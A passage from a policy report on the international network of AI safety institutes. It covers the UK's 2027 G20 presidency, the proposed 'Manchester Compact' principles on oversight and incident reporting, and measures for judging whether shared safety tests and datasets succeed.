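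The AI Impact Summit in February 2026 brought the Network's members to India, a large country outside the group. UK AISI said beforehand that the members would compare lessons, try their methods on real uses of AI and agree on priorities for the next phase. The July account of the Network's work lists new guidance and papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes, but no jointly built dataset or tool. The Hindi prompts for MLCommons suggest that Indian test-writers could add a great deal to such a dataset.

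Britain now has a chance to involve more countries through its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. Eight of the Network's ten members belong to the G20, and so do China, India and Brazil. Kenya and Singapore have no seats of their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that the prime minister has presented Britain as an honest broker. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact", and the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for it:

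- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

None of these principles yet commits a country to build or maintain anything. The second and third could most easily lead to shared tools. G20 members could adopt a common incident form, and a common protocol would let an evaluator in Brazil repeat a British test. Britain's institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting in Miami, and the prime minister has offered its expertise to other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China on board. Limits on the most powerful systems do need both countries, but an incident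 form needs them less, because it would be useful even if only Brazil, India and Britain adopted it.

### How to tell whether the work succeeded

Meetings and signatures are easy to count but don't show that anybody is better protected. Partners can check four other things, and should write down a target for each before the work starts.

Partners should measure use outside the founding group by counting the organisations that used the test or dataset in the past year but did not help build it. Download counts are a poor substitute because many people download a file and never open it. The Network wrote its July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators, so a fair measure of its use would be how many of those evaluators' published reports follow it.

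Institutes can save work by reusing each other's test results. If ten institutes need to know how a model handles fraud, one could run the full test and another could repeat a fifth of it, for a total of 1.2 runs instead of ten. Partners can record how often an institute accepted another's result and how often it repeated the work. *Safer together* supports mutual recognition of results but warns against relying on it for critical safety work, because a diplomatic dispute could end the arrangement. Each institute should therefore keep enough skill to run the most important tests itself.

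A shared test can lead to changes in models or rules. A developer might report in its release notes that it fixed a weakness the test found, or a regulator might name the test in its requirements. Partners should ask the developer what it changed and test the new version, because a model can improve for unrelated reasons.

In February 2026 UK AISI promised more detailed guidance later that year, and the Network completed it in July. The public had no comparable way to check the 2024 funding pledges. A benchmark's renewal schedule might set one date each year for adding new questions and another for reviewing old labels. If the owner of a shared item misses two renewals in a row, the successor should take over or the partners should retire the item.
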